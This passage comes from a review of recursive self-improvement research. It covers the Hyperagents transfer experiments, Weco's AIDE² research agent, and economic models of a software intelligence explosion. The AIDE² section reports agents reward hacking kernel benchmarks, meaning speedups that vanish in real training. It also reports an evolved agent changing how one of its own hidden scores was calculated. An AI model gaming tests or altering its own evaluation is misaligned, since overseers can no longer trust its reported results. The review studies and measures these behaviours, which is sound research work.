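The improver accounts for nearly all of the gain. The worst run with a transferred improver did far better than the best run with neither part. The old task-solver helped a great deal in one run and little or not at all in the others.

Comparing "improver only" with "neither part" is close to what Chen and colleagues call a swap test, which compares improvers that have the same starting point and equal budgets. Both improvers began with the same simple task-solver and had 50 attempts each. The budgets were not strictly matched, because attempts could use different amounts of resources, but the comparison is still much better evidence of improving skill than a rising task score.

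### What the improvers had learned

The evolved improvers contained tools that nobody had asked for, including a performance tracker and a memory file for conclusions and plans. The tracker recorded every generation's score and compared the average of the latest five with that of the previous five. In one run, the memory file showed that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers, at 63%, but rejected too many. Generation 64 was better balanced, with 61% accuracy. Generation 66 had fallen to 52% after an overcorrection and accepted 94% of papers. The improver planned to combine the strengths of generations 55 and 64.

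Another addition checked whether an agent was giving nearly the same answer every time. In one case it detected reviewers that accepted 99% of papers and were right 49% of the time. After a correction, their accuracy rose to 63%. A further addition was an instruction for the improver to attempt major changes while many rounds remained and only safe ones near the end.

None of this depends on the subject, so it could plausibly help with mathematics. But the researchers inferred its importance from reading the code. They did not repeat the transfer test with only the memory or only the tracker removed, so we don't know which tools mattered, or whether a simpler change to the improver's instructions accounted for most of the effect.

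### How much of the gain was formatting?

The original task-solver scored 0.0 on mathematics because its answers were in the wrong format, as in paper review. The underlying model may have been able to grade many solutions correctly from the start. Part of the rise to 0.630 therefore came from learning to format answers correctly.

That part could be large. According to one evolved grader's instructions, about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. If this figure is right, a program that gave every solution full marks in the correct format, without evaluating any of the mathematics, would score about 0.35, which is more than half of the measured gain.

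Finding and fixing a format error is still an improving skill, and one that the original improver mostly lacked. In three of its five runs, it made no progress in 50 attempts. An improver that checks why earlier attempts failed would probably notice the problem quickly. But a person could have made this repair with a line or two of instructions. The scoring procedure also sharpens the contrast, because a new version that gets none of its first ten tasks right is not tested on the rest.

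A better comparison would start both improvers from a grader that already gives answers in the right format. Zhang and colleagues partly did this by combining a transferred improver with ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by the benchmark's creators. After 200 rounds, the score on the 100 test tasks rose from 0.670 to 0.700, or three more correct grades. On the full benchmark, which includes tasks used during development, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognising partly or almost correct solutions, whereas the old one tended to give either full marks or none.

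This gain cannot come from fixing the format, and it is much smaller than 0.630. The experiment had no matching run with the original improver, so it shows that the system can improve a good grader, but not that the transferred skill caused the gain.

### A head start that mostly disappears

The researchers also ran the complete system on mathematics for 200 rounds, letting the improvers keep changing. The median test score reached 0.640 when the system started from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from scratch. The difference is not statistically significant.

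So a fresh hyperagent, given enough rounds, builds an improver about as useful for this task as the transferred one. Transfer gives a head start, but there is little sign that it leads to a higher final score. Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that gains become harder at higher scores, but ProofAutoGrader's 0.670 shows that a better grader was possible, so the two groups converged while there was still room to improve.

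The head start also uses tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The researchers estimate that 100 rounds on papers and robots use about 84 million. At the same rates, 50 rounds on mathematics would add about 22 million, bringing the total to 106 million, while 200 rounds from scratch would use about 88 million. If a fresh hyperagent really needs all 200 rounds, the transferred improver uses more tokens for one new subject but fewer for two, at about 128 million against 176 million.

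The 200-round experiment is also the study's closest test of whether the gains compound. The transferred improvers were better at building task-solvers, but imp@50 keeps the improver fixed, so it cannot show whether they were better at producing further improvers. Chen and colleagues say a claim of compounding requires repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage keeps growing, as well as a report of the total cost. The study's evidence is one transfer followed by a near tie, which falls well short of that standard.

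In the March 2026 abstract, Zhang and colleagues described the improvers' gains as accumulating across runs. In the November revision, they state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, which fits the evidence better. They also report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be why.

A separate experiment made one of the fixed parts editable. Hyperagents started by selecting parents at random and could rewrite the selection rule. In every run, they soon invented a version of a well-known method that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to agents with few children. The average test score on papers and robots was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the results give no sign that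 the system can yet choose parents better than its designers can.

### Later tests of transferable improving skill

*Predict Before You Modify* tests transfer between the same subjects, but with a smaller part of the improver. It adds to the Hyperagents code a program that predicts how each proposed edit will affect individual tasks. The researchers let this predictor develop on papers and robots, then transferred it alone to mathematics grading. On 100 held-out tasks, median accuracy with the transferred predictor was 4 points higher than with a new predictor and 8 points higher than with ordinary hyperagents. Only the 4-point difference measures transfer, because a new predictor also improves on ordinary hyperagents. The gain is modest, about four tasks, but it comes from a different research group.

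How well an improver's skill transfers also seems to depend on the subjects it learned from. *FreeEvolve* (2026) froze written instructions for how to improve an agent and used them in new settings. Instructions learned in one setting transferred unevenly and lowered the average score on a test of command-line work, while instructions learned in two settings together improved every measure. The hyperagents that Zhang and colleagues transferred had also learned from two subjects at once, so their result may not hold for an improver that had learned only from papers or only from robots.

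*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for hyperagents on six games, grouped by whether they mainly require exploration, reasoning or planning. Agents that had improved on one game did better on games from another group in five of the eight directions tested. In two cases they beat agents that had practised directly on the game Hero, though direct practice had slightly lowered the score there.

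The hyperagents carried over a better way of playing, not skill at improving. They could edit their improvers, but none of the changes they kept in these runs did so. Permission to edit the improver is therefore not enough to make it change, let alone get better.

Xu and colleagues then adapted the method to an existing scaffold from DeepSeek and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve. Between 20% and 45% of the retained changes now concerned the improver. On new instances of a combat game, the original scaffold scored 0.751. The version with DeepSeek's model reached 1.207 with a fixed improver and 1.326 with an evolving one. The fixed improver achieved about 79% of the gain seen with the evolving one, similar to the share of Absolute Zero's gain that came without training its proposer. This is only weak evidence of a better improver, because it covers one game and does not test the old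 and new improvers from the same starting point.

### A general improver for narrow tasks

The mathematics experiment shows that the ability to improve can be more general than any skill it produces. Reviewing papers does not teach an agent to grade proofs, and the transferred hyperagents scored zero on their first attempt. They pulled ahead only over later attempts.

AlphaZero also combined a general method with narrow results, but people designed that method. In Hyperagents, the self-improvement loop wrote some of the general method, and practice on tasks involving papers and robots made the system faster at learning in a new domain.

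On this evidence, hyperagents meet the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires a system to become better at making improvements. They do so for a limited number of rounds, and partly by learning a basic fix. They do not meet a definition that requires general ability to rise, because each task-solver remains specialised and the underlying model never changes.

The improver helped with several unrelated subjects, but it did much the same work in each. Every subject had an automatic score, and the improver read it, edited the instructions and Python code around a frozen model, and tried again. An improver can therefore help with many kinds of task while doing only one specialised kind of engineering. Memory files and performance records might also help with designing or training a new model, but grading mathematics does not test that, and feedback on that work would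 be slower and far more expensive.

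## A research agent that is itself rewritten: AIDE²

Hyperagents learned to improve programs that review papers and grade proofs, which is still some way from building better AI. AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco AI, rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research and scores each version on tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's scaffold. Weco sells automated research tools, and AIDE² grew out of its agent AIDE, which searches through candidate programs and refines the promising ones, according to Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*.

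### One research loop inside another

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two loops, one of which runs inside the other.

The inner agent receives a working program and a score to raise. It edits the program, runs it, reads the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the programs. The agent then submits one solution of its choice, and a private test scores that solution on data the agent has never seen.

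The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent along with their grades, and rewrites the best version so far. The new version attempts every task several times. Its grade is the average of its private scores r over the T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> r<sub>t</sub>(a)

If the new version's grade beats the previous best, it replaces the old version and the next rewrite starts from it. Otherwise the loop discards the new version.

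The dollar limit prevents a version from winning by spending more. The private test also matters, because about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the best version on the scores the inner agent could see. However, the outer agent sees the private grades, so a long run can still fit the inner agent to the tasks used for selection.

Those tasks cover training models, designing algorithms for contest-style optimisation problems, and improving the scaffolds of AI agents. The inner agent runs on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model changes during the run.

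### The improver does not change

In the main run, the outer agent, a product that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, makes all the rewrites. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the improver I stays fixed while X, the inner agent, gets better. Each accepted version of the inner agent becomes the code that the outer agent edits next, but never does any editing itself.

Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because every accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next one. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which introduced SICA, applies a stricter standard and classes an earlier system as "not self-improving" because one agent performed the tasks and a separate one improved that agent. The main run of AIDE² would also fail this stricter standard.

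Weco has a reasonable defence. The two agents largely share a design, so an evolved inner agent can take over the outer role. One of the skills the grade measures is also improving scaffolds, which is exactly what the outer agent does. The grade should therefore be a better guide to an agent's skill as an improver than the coding scores that steered the Darwin Gödel Machine. But only a separate experiment can show whether a version with a higher grade is a better improver.

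### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent made 99 proposals, and the loop accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent on the same tasks. Two more runs of the same procedure accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues treat repeated acceptance as a sign that the improvement was sustained and not a single lucky find. The count alone is weak evidence of that. Suppose all 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by chance. The second grade would have a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of new records is

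1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The three runs averaged 4.3 records. Many rewrites make an agent worse or break it, so chance alone would probably produce fewer. Still, the size of the improvement is more informative than the number of records, and tests outside the loop are more informative than either.

### Do the gains reach other research tasks?

Srikanth and colleagues tested two of the accepted versions, AIDE<sub>47</sub> and AIDE<sub>85</sub>, named after the steps that produced them. They used four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. ALE-Bench consists of long optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of research code on subjects such as privacy and robustness. In the fourth test, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve a physics-based weather model. The figure after ± is the standard error, a measure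 of how uncertain each average is:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | AIDE<sub>47</sub> | AIDE<sub>85</sub> | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
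| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four, which is good evidence that the loop found more than tricks for its own tasks. The comparison with the human-built agent is more mixed. AIDE<sub>85</sub> clearly beat it on ALE-Bench, where two years of human engineering had apparently brought no gain over the starting agent. The two tied on FML-Bench, and AIDE<sub>85</sub>'s lead on MLE-Bench is about as large as the uncertainty.

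The human-built agent is a reasonably strong baseline. On FML-Bench, it scored above six other research agents, including Karpathy's autoresearch, though the margins among the leaders were small. Srikanth and colleagues left out the agent introduced by the benchmark's developers because they wanted to compare agents developed independently of the benchmark.

Almost all of the gain on three of the benchmarks came by step 47, and only ALE-Bench improved clearly in the second half of the run. AIDE<sub>47</sub> scored slightly higher than AIDE<sub>85</sub> on MLE-Bench and the weather task, though both differences could be noise. Some unevenness is expected, because a score that averages over several kinds of task can rise when only one kind improves.

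The weather task is the best test of breadth, since the selection tasks included neither weather nor physics. The agent edits the part of the model that calculates how the atmosphere moves. Its score depends on how the model's forecasts of temperature, pressure and wind, from one to 15 days ahead, compare with the recorded weather. In all three of their runs, both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the calculation and gained about 0.8. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found something comparable in one run at most.

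The evolved agents were much more reliable at finding a solution that the older agents could sometimes reach. The result covers one task and three runs per agent, which is weak evidence for a claim about unfamiliar domains. The task also has the same form as the others, in which the agent edits a program to raise a number. None of the four benchmarks tests whether an agent can decide which research question is worth pursuing.

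The gains also carried over to stronger models. Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting agent and AIDE<sub>85</sub> with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and raised the budget from $5 to $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, AIDE<sub>85</sub> with the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, while the starting agent with Fable 5 scored 1796. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, where the difference with Fable 5 was within the uncertainty. Some of the advantage on ALE-Bench comes from avoiding a failure that stopped 48 of the starting agent's larger-budget runs early, when their prompts grew too long for the model to read.

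### What the loop changed in the agent

The starting agent always builds on its highest-scoring program. In one ALE-Bench run, nearly all of its solutions descended from a single first draft. AIDE<sub>85</sub> instead follows five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every program inherits its parent's strategy. At each step, the agent picks a strategy and works on the best program labeled with that strategy.

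To pick one, it usually applies a standard rule called UCB1, which favours strategies that have done well but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. In the rule's usual form, the agent picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of steps so far and n is the number that used this strategy. Suppose that after 40 steps one strategy has had 25 tries and averages 0.70, while another has had four and averages 0.60. Their values are about 1.24 and 1.96, so the neglected strategy gets the next try. In 30% of steps the agent draws a strategy at random instead, favouring those with the best top scores.

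Every five steps, AIDE<sub>85</sub> also takes the best program overall and continues it under a different strategy. For example, if careful tuning has stopped helping, an aggressive rewrite of the tuned program may still improve it, without the agent having to start again from an empty file.

The other main change is to memory. The starting agent puts every earlier program and its output into the prompt, so its prompts keep growing. AIDE<sub>85</sub> includes only a short summary of the original program and the most recent attempts. When at least 15% of its programs have crashed, it adds up to three recurring error messages as a warning. By the end of a run, its prompts were about seven times smaller than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. They were also several times smaller than the human-built agent's.

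With a fixed dollar budget, shorter prompts allow more attempts. This makes the agent more efficient at research, but it is a different kind of gain from having better ideas. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* does not separate the effects of the individual changes, and some parts of the evolved code may do nothing, according to its discussion section.

The rejected proposals show how much the budget shaped the design. The outer agent repeatedly suggested combining several answers by majority vote, a common way to improve reliability. The loop never kept this change, and the outer agent noted in its own analyses that the extra calls used money that could have paid for more search. Tournaments in which a language model compared candidates did much worse, lowering the grade by 0.090. Some of these ideas might have survived with a larger budget.

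### Less reward hacking, with some caveats

A loop that rewards high scores might well produce agents that cheat. Srikanth and colleagues looked for cheating on kernel optimization, a kind of task the run had not included. Each agent sped up a kernel in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a real model and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speedup, or crashed, during training.

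| Agent | Reward hacking (% of 38 cases) |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55 |
| AIDE<sub>47</sub> | 39 |
| AIDE<sub>85</sub> | 32 |
| Human-built agent | 39 |

The loop had never measured this behaviour, so the fall is a useful side effect. There were nine fewer cases than with the starting agent but only three fewer than with the human-built one, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The measure also counts any kernel whose speedup doesn't carry over to real use, whether the agent exploited the test or just tuned too closely to it. An agent that found fewer speedups of any kind would also appear to exploit the test less.

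It is unclear which changes were responsible. AIDE<sub>85</sub> includes a reminder in every coding prompt that a private test will score the model's work, and it prompts the model again after an almost empty program. A third safeguard penalises suspiciously high scores. Srikanth and colleagues replayed that rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent submitted, because the penalty does not change the order of the candidates.

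AIDE<sub>85</sub> also includes a patch that fixes a bug in the private scoring script for one selection task. The bug made every test case fail if any one did. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the test when it might have exploited it. But the patch also means that a rewritten agent changed how one of its own hidden scores was calculated. A solution that failed one case could now get credit for the others, so part of the main run's rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may reflect a fairer test rather than a better agent. The patch cannot explain the gains on the four outside benchmarks.

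### The ignition test

Weco ran what it calls the ignition test to find out whether the evolved agents were also better improvers. The name comes from the idea that self-improvement could speed up only if the new agents run the improvement loop better than the agent that discovered them.

Two groups of runs started with the same inner agent, AIDE<sub>47</sub>. In one group, AIDE<sub>47</sub> also took over the outer role and rewrote copies of itself. In the other, the human-built agent did the rewriting, as in the main run. Each group had three runs of 50 steps:

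| Outer agent | Average final grade | Steps to approach its final level |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE<sub>47</sub> | 0.780 | about 20 |
| Human-built agent | 0.782 | about 40 |

This is a proper swap test as Chen and colleagues define it, and it measures much the same thing as imp@k in Hyperagents. The test's weakness is its small number of runs.

The final grades differ by only 0.002, and Srikanth and colleagues regard even differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between single versions as small compared with ordinary variation. The difference in speed is more striking, but they don't claim that AIDE<sub>47</sub> needs fewer steps, because three runs per group are too few to establish it. One lucky acceptance can shift a group's average curve by many steps. The speed measure also counts steps to each group's own final level, so a group still improving late in the run will look slow. Counting steps to one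 shared grade would be fairer.

The AIDE² paper concludes only that AIDE<sub>47</sub> was not obviously worse in the outer role. This is still useful to know, because an agent evolved on ordinary research tasks could easily have failed at rewriting a whole research agent.

A clearer answer would take many runs. Results are noisy because each inner agent's search takes a different course every time, and because the loop builds on whichever version happened to get the best grade. Suppose final grades typically varied by 0.01 from run to run. Weco would then need about 16 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 at the usual 5% threshold, and about 63 per group for a difference of 0.005. Each 50-step run would last about four days if it took half as long as the main run.

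Srikanth and colleagues say a stronger conclusion also requires testing the final agent from every run on outside benchmarks, because a better improver should produce agents that are better at research, not just higher grades on the selection tasks. Those grades may also be close to a ceiling. The main run ended at 0.778, about the same as both groups in the ignition test. If Gemini 3 Flash can't do much better on those tasks within the budget, even an excellent improver would finish at about 0.78 and would differ from a weaker one only in how quickly it got there.

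AIDE<sub>47</sub> had beaten the human-built agent on three of the four outside benchmarks and tied on the fourth, but it was not measurably better at improving research agents. This may be because its short prompts save money, which buys extra attempts only when the limit is in dollars. The ignition test fixed the number of steps, as did FML-Bench, the outside benchmark where the two agents tied. A dollar limit on the whole outer loop would probably not help AIDE<sub>47</sub> much either, since most of the cost there comes from testing each new version, not from proposing it.

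The test is also harder than the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires, because AIDE<sub>47</sub> had to beat a human-built agent that took two years to engineer, rather than the much simpler agent it descends from. If that starting agent is poor at improving agents, the loop may have raised this ability considerably without passing the human-built agent. A third group of runs, with the starting agent in the outer role, would test this. So far, AIDE² has shown gains across several kinds of AI research task, but not in the ability to produce such gains.

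### "First evidence" and how others read it

Weco announced the result on 14 July 2026, about two months before the paper. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco described the work as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. The wording spread quickly. The next day, *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), from the newsletter The Innermost Loop, opened with the claim that the singularity had "just tested its own ignition switch". Weco did run a test, but it did not find ignition.

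The announcement was more careful than its headline. Noqta quotes Weco as writing that "we believe we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system". The paper drops the claim to be first and cites earlier self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. It claims that an agent can improve its own research efficiency. It calls the ignition test inconclusive, whereas Noqta's account of the announcement presents faster convergence as a finding. Reward hacking fell from 63% to 34% in the figures reported in July, and from 55% to 32% in those reported in the paper. The paper also adds FML-Bench to the three original benchmarks.

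Whether AIDE² was the first example of recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. If the definition requires a system to become better at making improvements, Hyperagents has stronger evidence and appeared four months earlier. AIDE² added a comparison with a serious human-built competitor, a budget in dollars, and outside tests on real research code.

Weco has its own scale for such claims, which the blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, sets out:

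| Level | What it requires | Status of AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI can run the loop, but people improve the agent faster | Passed |
| 1, "Net Positive" | Self-improvement pays off better than human development | Claimed |
| 2, "Ignition" | The improved agent is a better improver | Tested, not claimed |
| 3 | Progress keeps speeding up on the same budget | Not claimed |

A loop can reach Level 1 with an improver that never changes. Only Level 2 matches the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement. In Noqta's version of the scale, Level 1 also requires gains that generalise beyond the selection tasks, so general gains are required at a lower level than recursion.

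The case for Level 1 rests on comparing eight days of computing with two years of engineering, a ratio of about 90 to 1 in calendar time. This overstates the loop's advantage because the outer agent was itself the product of those two years, so the loop started with the engineers' work. Weco's engineers also had to build something that customers could use, while the evolved agent's code is complex, hard to interpret and harder to fit into an existing product. A fair comparison would include cost, setting the computing bill for all three runs against the engineers' salaries. The ratio doesn't measure how much such a tool speeds up a whole company's research.

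Outside reviewers have mostly accepted the run but questioned its implications. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes that the results come from Weco itself and still lack adequate independent replication. In 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, the researcher Zhimin Zhao sets four conditions for open-ended self-improvement: the changes must last, the loop must run by itself, the new version must be better at producing the next improvement, and the process must stay reliable and under control. Zhao accepts that systems such as AIDE² have met the first two within fixed limits, but finds no adequate public evidence for the third. On the fourth, Zhao notes that hidden tests reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

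*From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review of influential papers on language models, similarly lists the eight-day run among documented results and leaves open whether such improvement compounds beyond bounded benchmarks. The survey by Wu, Wen and colleagues, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, compares studies on independent testing, control of resources, transfer and number of rounds. AIDE² does well on the last three. Independent testing would require another group to run the loop with its own tasks and budget, preferably with the starting agent as one of the improvers.

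## The argument that AI research is the one domain that matters

AIDE² improved at several kinds of AI research task, though not measurably at producing better research agents. AI research is special among narrow fields because it produces AI systems. A better AI researcher might build a researcher better than itself, whereas a better chess program doesn't help anyone build the next one. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that leading AI companies will soon have automated workforces in the hundreds of thousands, whose only objective is to make themselves smarter.

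### The argument in four steps

1. AI research is the work of making better AI systems, so a system that is good at it produces better AI systems. This is true by definition.
2. Some of those better systems are better at AI research. A system that is good at AI research and little else could therefore raise its successor's ability at AI research. This is an empirical claim, because the improvements might all go into other abilities.
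3. The successors repeat the process, and their growing ability makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. This is also empirical.
4. The successors may be general, because companies direct their AI research at general models. This is empirical too, since methods that produce better AI researchers might not produce better doctors or lawyers.

Good assumed a machine that surpasses people at everything, but this argument needs only the one skill that his steps use. If step 2 holds round after round, the system meets the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement. Step 3 is needed only for progress to keep speeding up, and step 4 only for the gains to become general.

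### More researchers against harder problems

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so they estimate that the computers that trained one in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

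In their toy model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The papers make AI cheaper to run, so the same computers can hold more researchers, but each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last. The outcome depends on how many more:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
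| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers triples with each doubling, progress continues but slows down. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would end the process well before that.

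Eth and Davidson summarise this with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Software has doubled when AI systems can do twice as much research on the same computers, whether because twice as many copies fit or because each copy is better. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the last, with twice the research capacity to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

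2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even then, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this to the yearly progress of leading systems at the time, including the contribution from hardware growth.

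On fixed hardware, r > 1 amounts to Sunehag's criterion that each improvement takes less work than the last. In the faster scenario, the second doubling takes 50% more papers than the first, but each paper takes half the computation, so the total work falls by a quarter. Sunehag also points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work, for instance because more contributors join. A company that keeps buying computers could therefore progress faster without any recursive gain.

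Eth and Davidson base their estimate of r on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for better prompts, scaffolds and new abilities, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because past progress came while computing power was growing quickly. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, provided hardware stays fixed and people do not prevent it.

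That range includes values above and below 1, so the evidence makes step 3 a serious possibility but does not establish it. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of research effort. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also models how far software is from its limits and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

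### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a model that also covers the period before full automation. Two of the nine economists work at METR. They use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half the computation |
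| Ȧ | The rate at which A improves |
| C | The capabilities of AI models |
| L | Human research labour |
| T, E, K | Computing power for training models, for experiments and for running AI researchers |
| D | Training data |
| R | Total research effort, which combines L, E and K |
| ε<sub>Y,X</sub> | Elasticity, the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1% and other inputs stay the same |

In the main loop, better algorithms (A) raise capabilities (C), which raise the rate of further improvement (Ȧ). Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The condition is

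ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> + ε<sub>Ȧ,C</sub> × ε<sub>C,A</sub> > 1

Here ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> measures how past progress affects the difficulty of new discoveries, and the product measures the strength of the feedback loop through better AI. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of A is Ȧ/A, which falls if A rises by 1% and Ȧ by only 0.8%.

Suppose ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> is 0.3, 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. The total is 0.3 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, so progress slows down. If 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.4%, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. Better AI helps to produce better AI in both cases, but a modest difference in how much it helps determines whether progress accelerates.

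To compare the condition with data, the economists rewrite it in terms of research effort:

ε<sub>Ȧ,R</sub> / (1 − ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub>) × ε<sub>R,C</sub> × ε<sub>C,A</sub> > 1

The fraction is the return to research, which plays the same role as r. Once AI does all the research, Eth and Davidson's way of measuring software makes the other two factors multiply to 1, which leaves the condition r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives an ε<sub>C,A</sub> of about 6.5. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since February 2025 is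 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6.

That estimate uses engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. But the effect of each extra point has probably been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate its current size. The result is also sensitive to the return to research. If that return were 2, the threshold would be about 8% per point, and the same 9% would exceed it. In a note on the paper, METR researchers describe the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the model, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

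### Bottlenecks

Suppose that coding takes up half of research time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 50 days of other work and five of coding. The speedup is

1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Even instant coding would leave the other 50 days, so the speedup can never exceed 2. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The limit rises steeply as AI takes over more of the work:

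| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI is ten times faster | Speedup if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Eth and Davidson use the 95% case to argue that progress could speed up greatly before full automation, because researchers would put all their time into the remaining 5% of tasks, giving those tasks 20 times the effort. That effort would produce less than 20 times the progress if the remaining tasks are hard to divide, which may be true of choosing a research direction. Researchers could also exceed the limit of 2 by moving to projects that need more code and less of everything else.

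World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calculates that automating only 13% of tasks could be enough for explosive economic growth, but the figure assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. If those tasks did hold back the rest, AI's contribution would trail off unless new tasks were automated fast enough to compensate.

Computing power may be a harder bottleneck than people's time, because a thousand more AI researchers still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labour and computing power start with equal weight, and σ is below 1, unlimited labour on fixed computers can multiply the rate of research by at most

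2<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

The limit is 2 when σ is 0.5, as in the coding example, about 5 when σ is 0.7, and 512 when σ is 0.9. There is no limit when σ is 1 or more. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett point out that σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. They say that at that value a software explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and they consider such an explosion unlikely.

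They also acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to produce one from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The limit differs a hundredfold between 0.7 and 0.9, so a figure estimated from factories is a reason for caution but cannot settle the question.

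Eth and Davidson give several replies. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. And AI researchers could concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as improving prompts and scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² show that loops of this kind can find improvements while the underlying model stays frozen, though neither shows that they can keep finding them for long.

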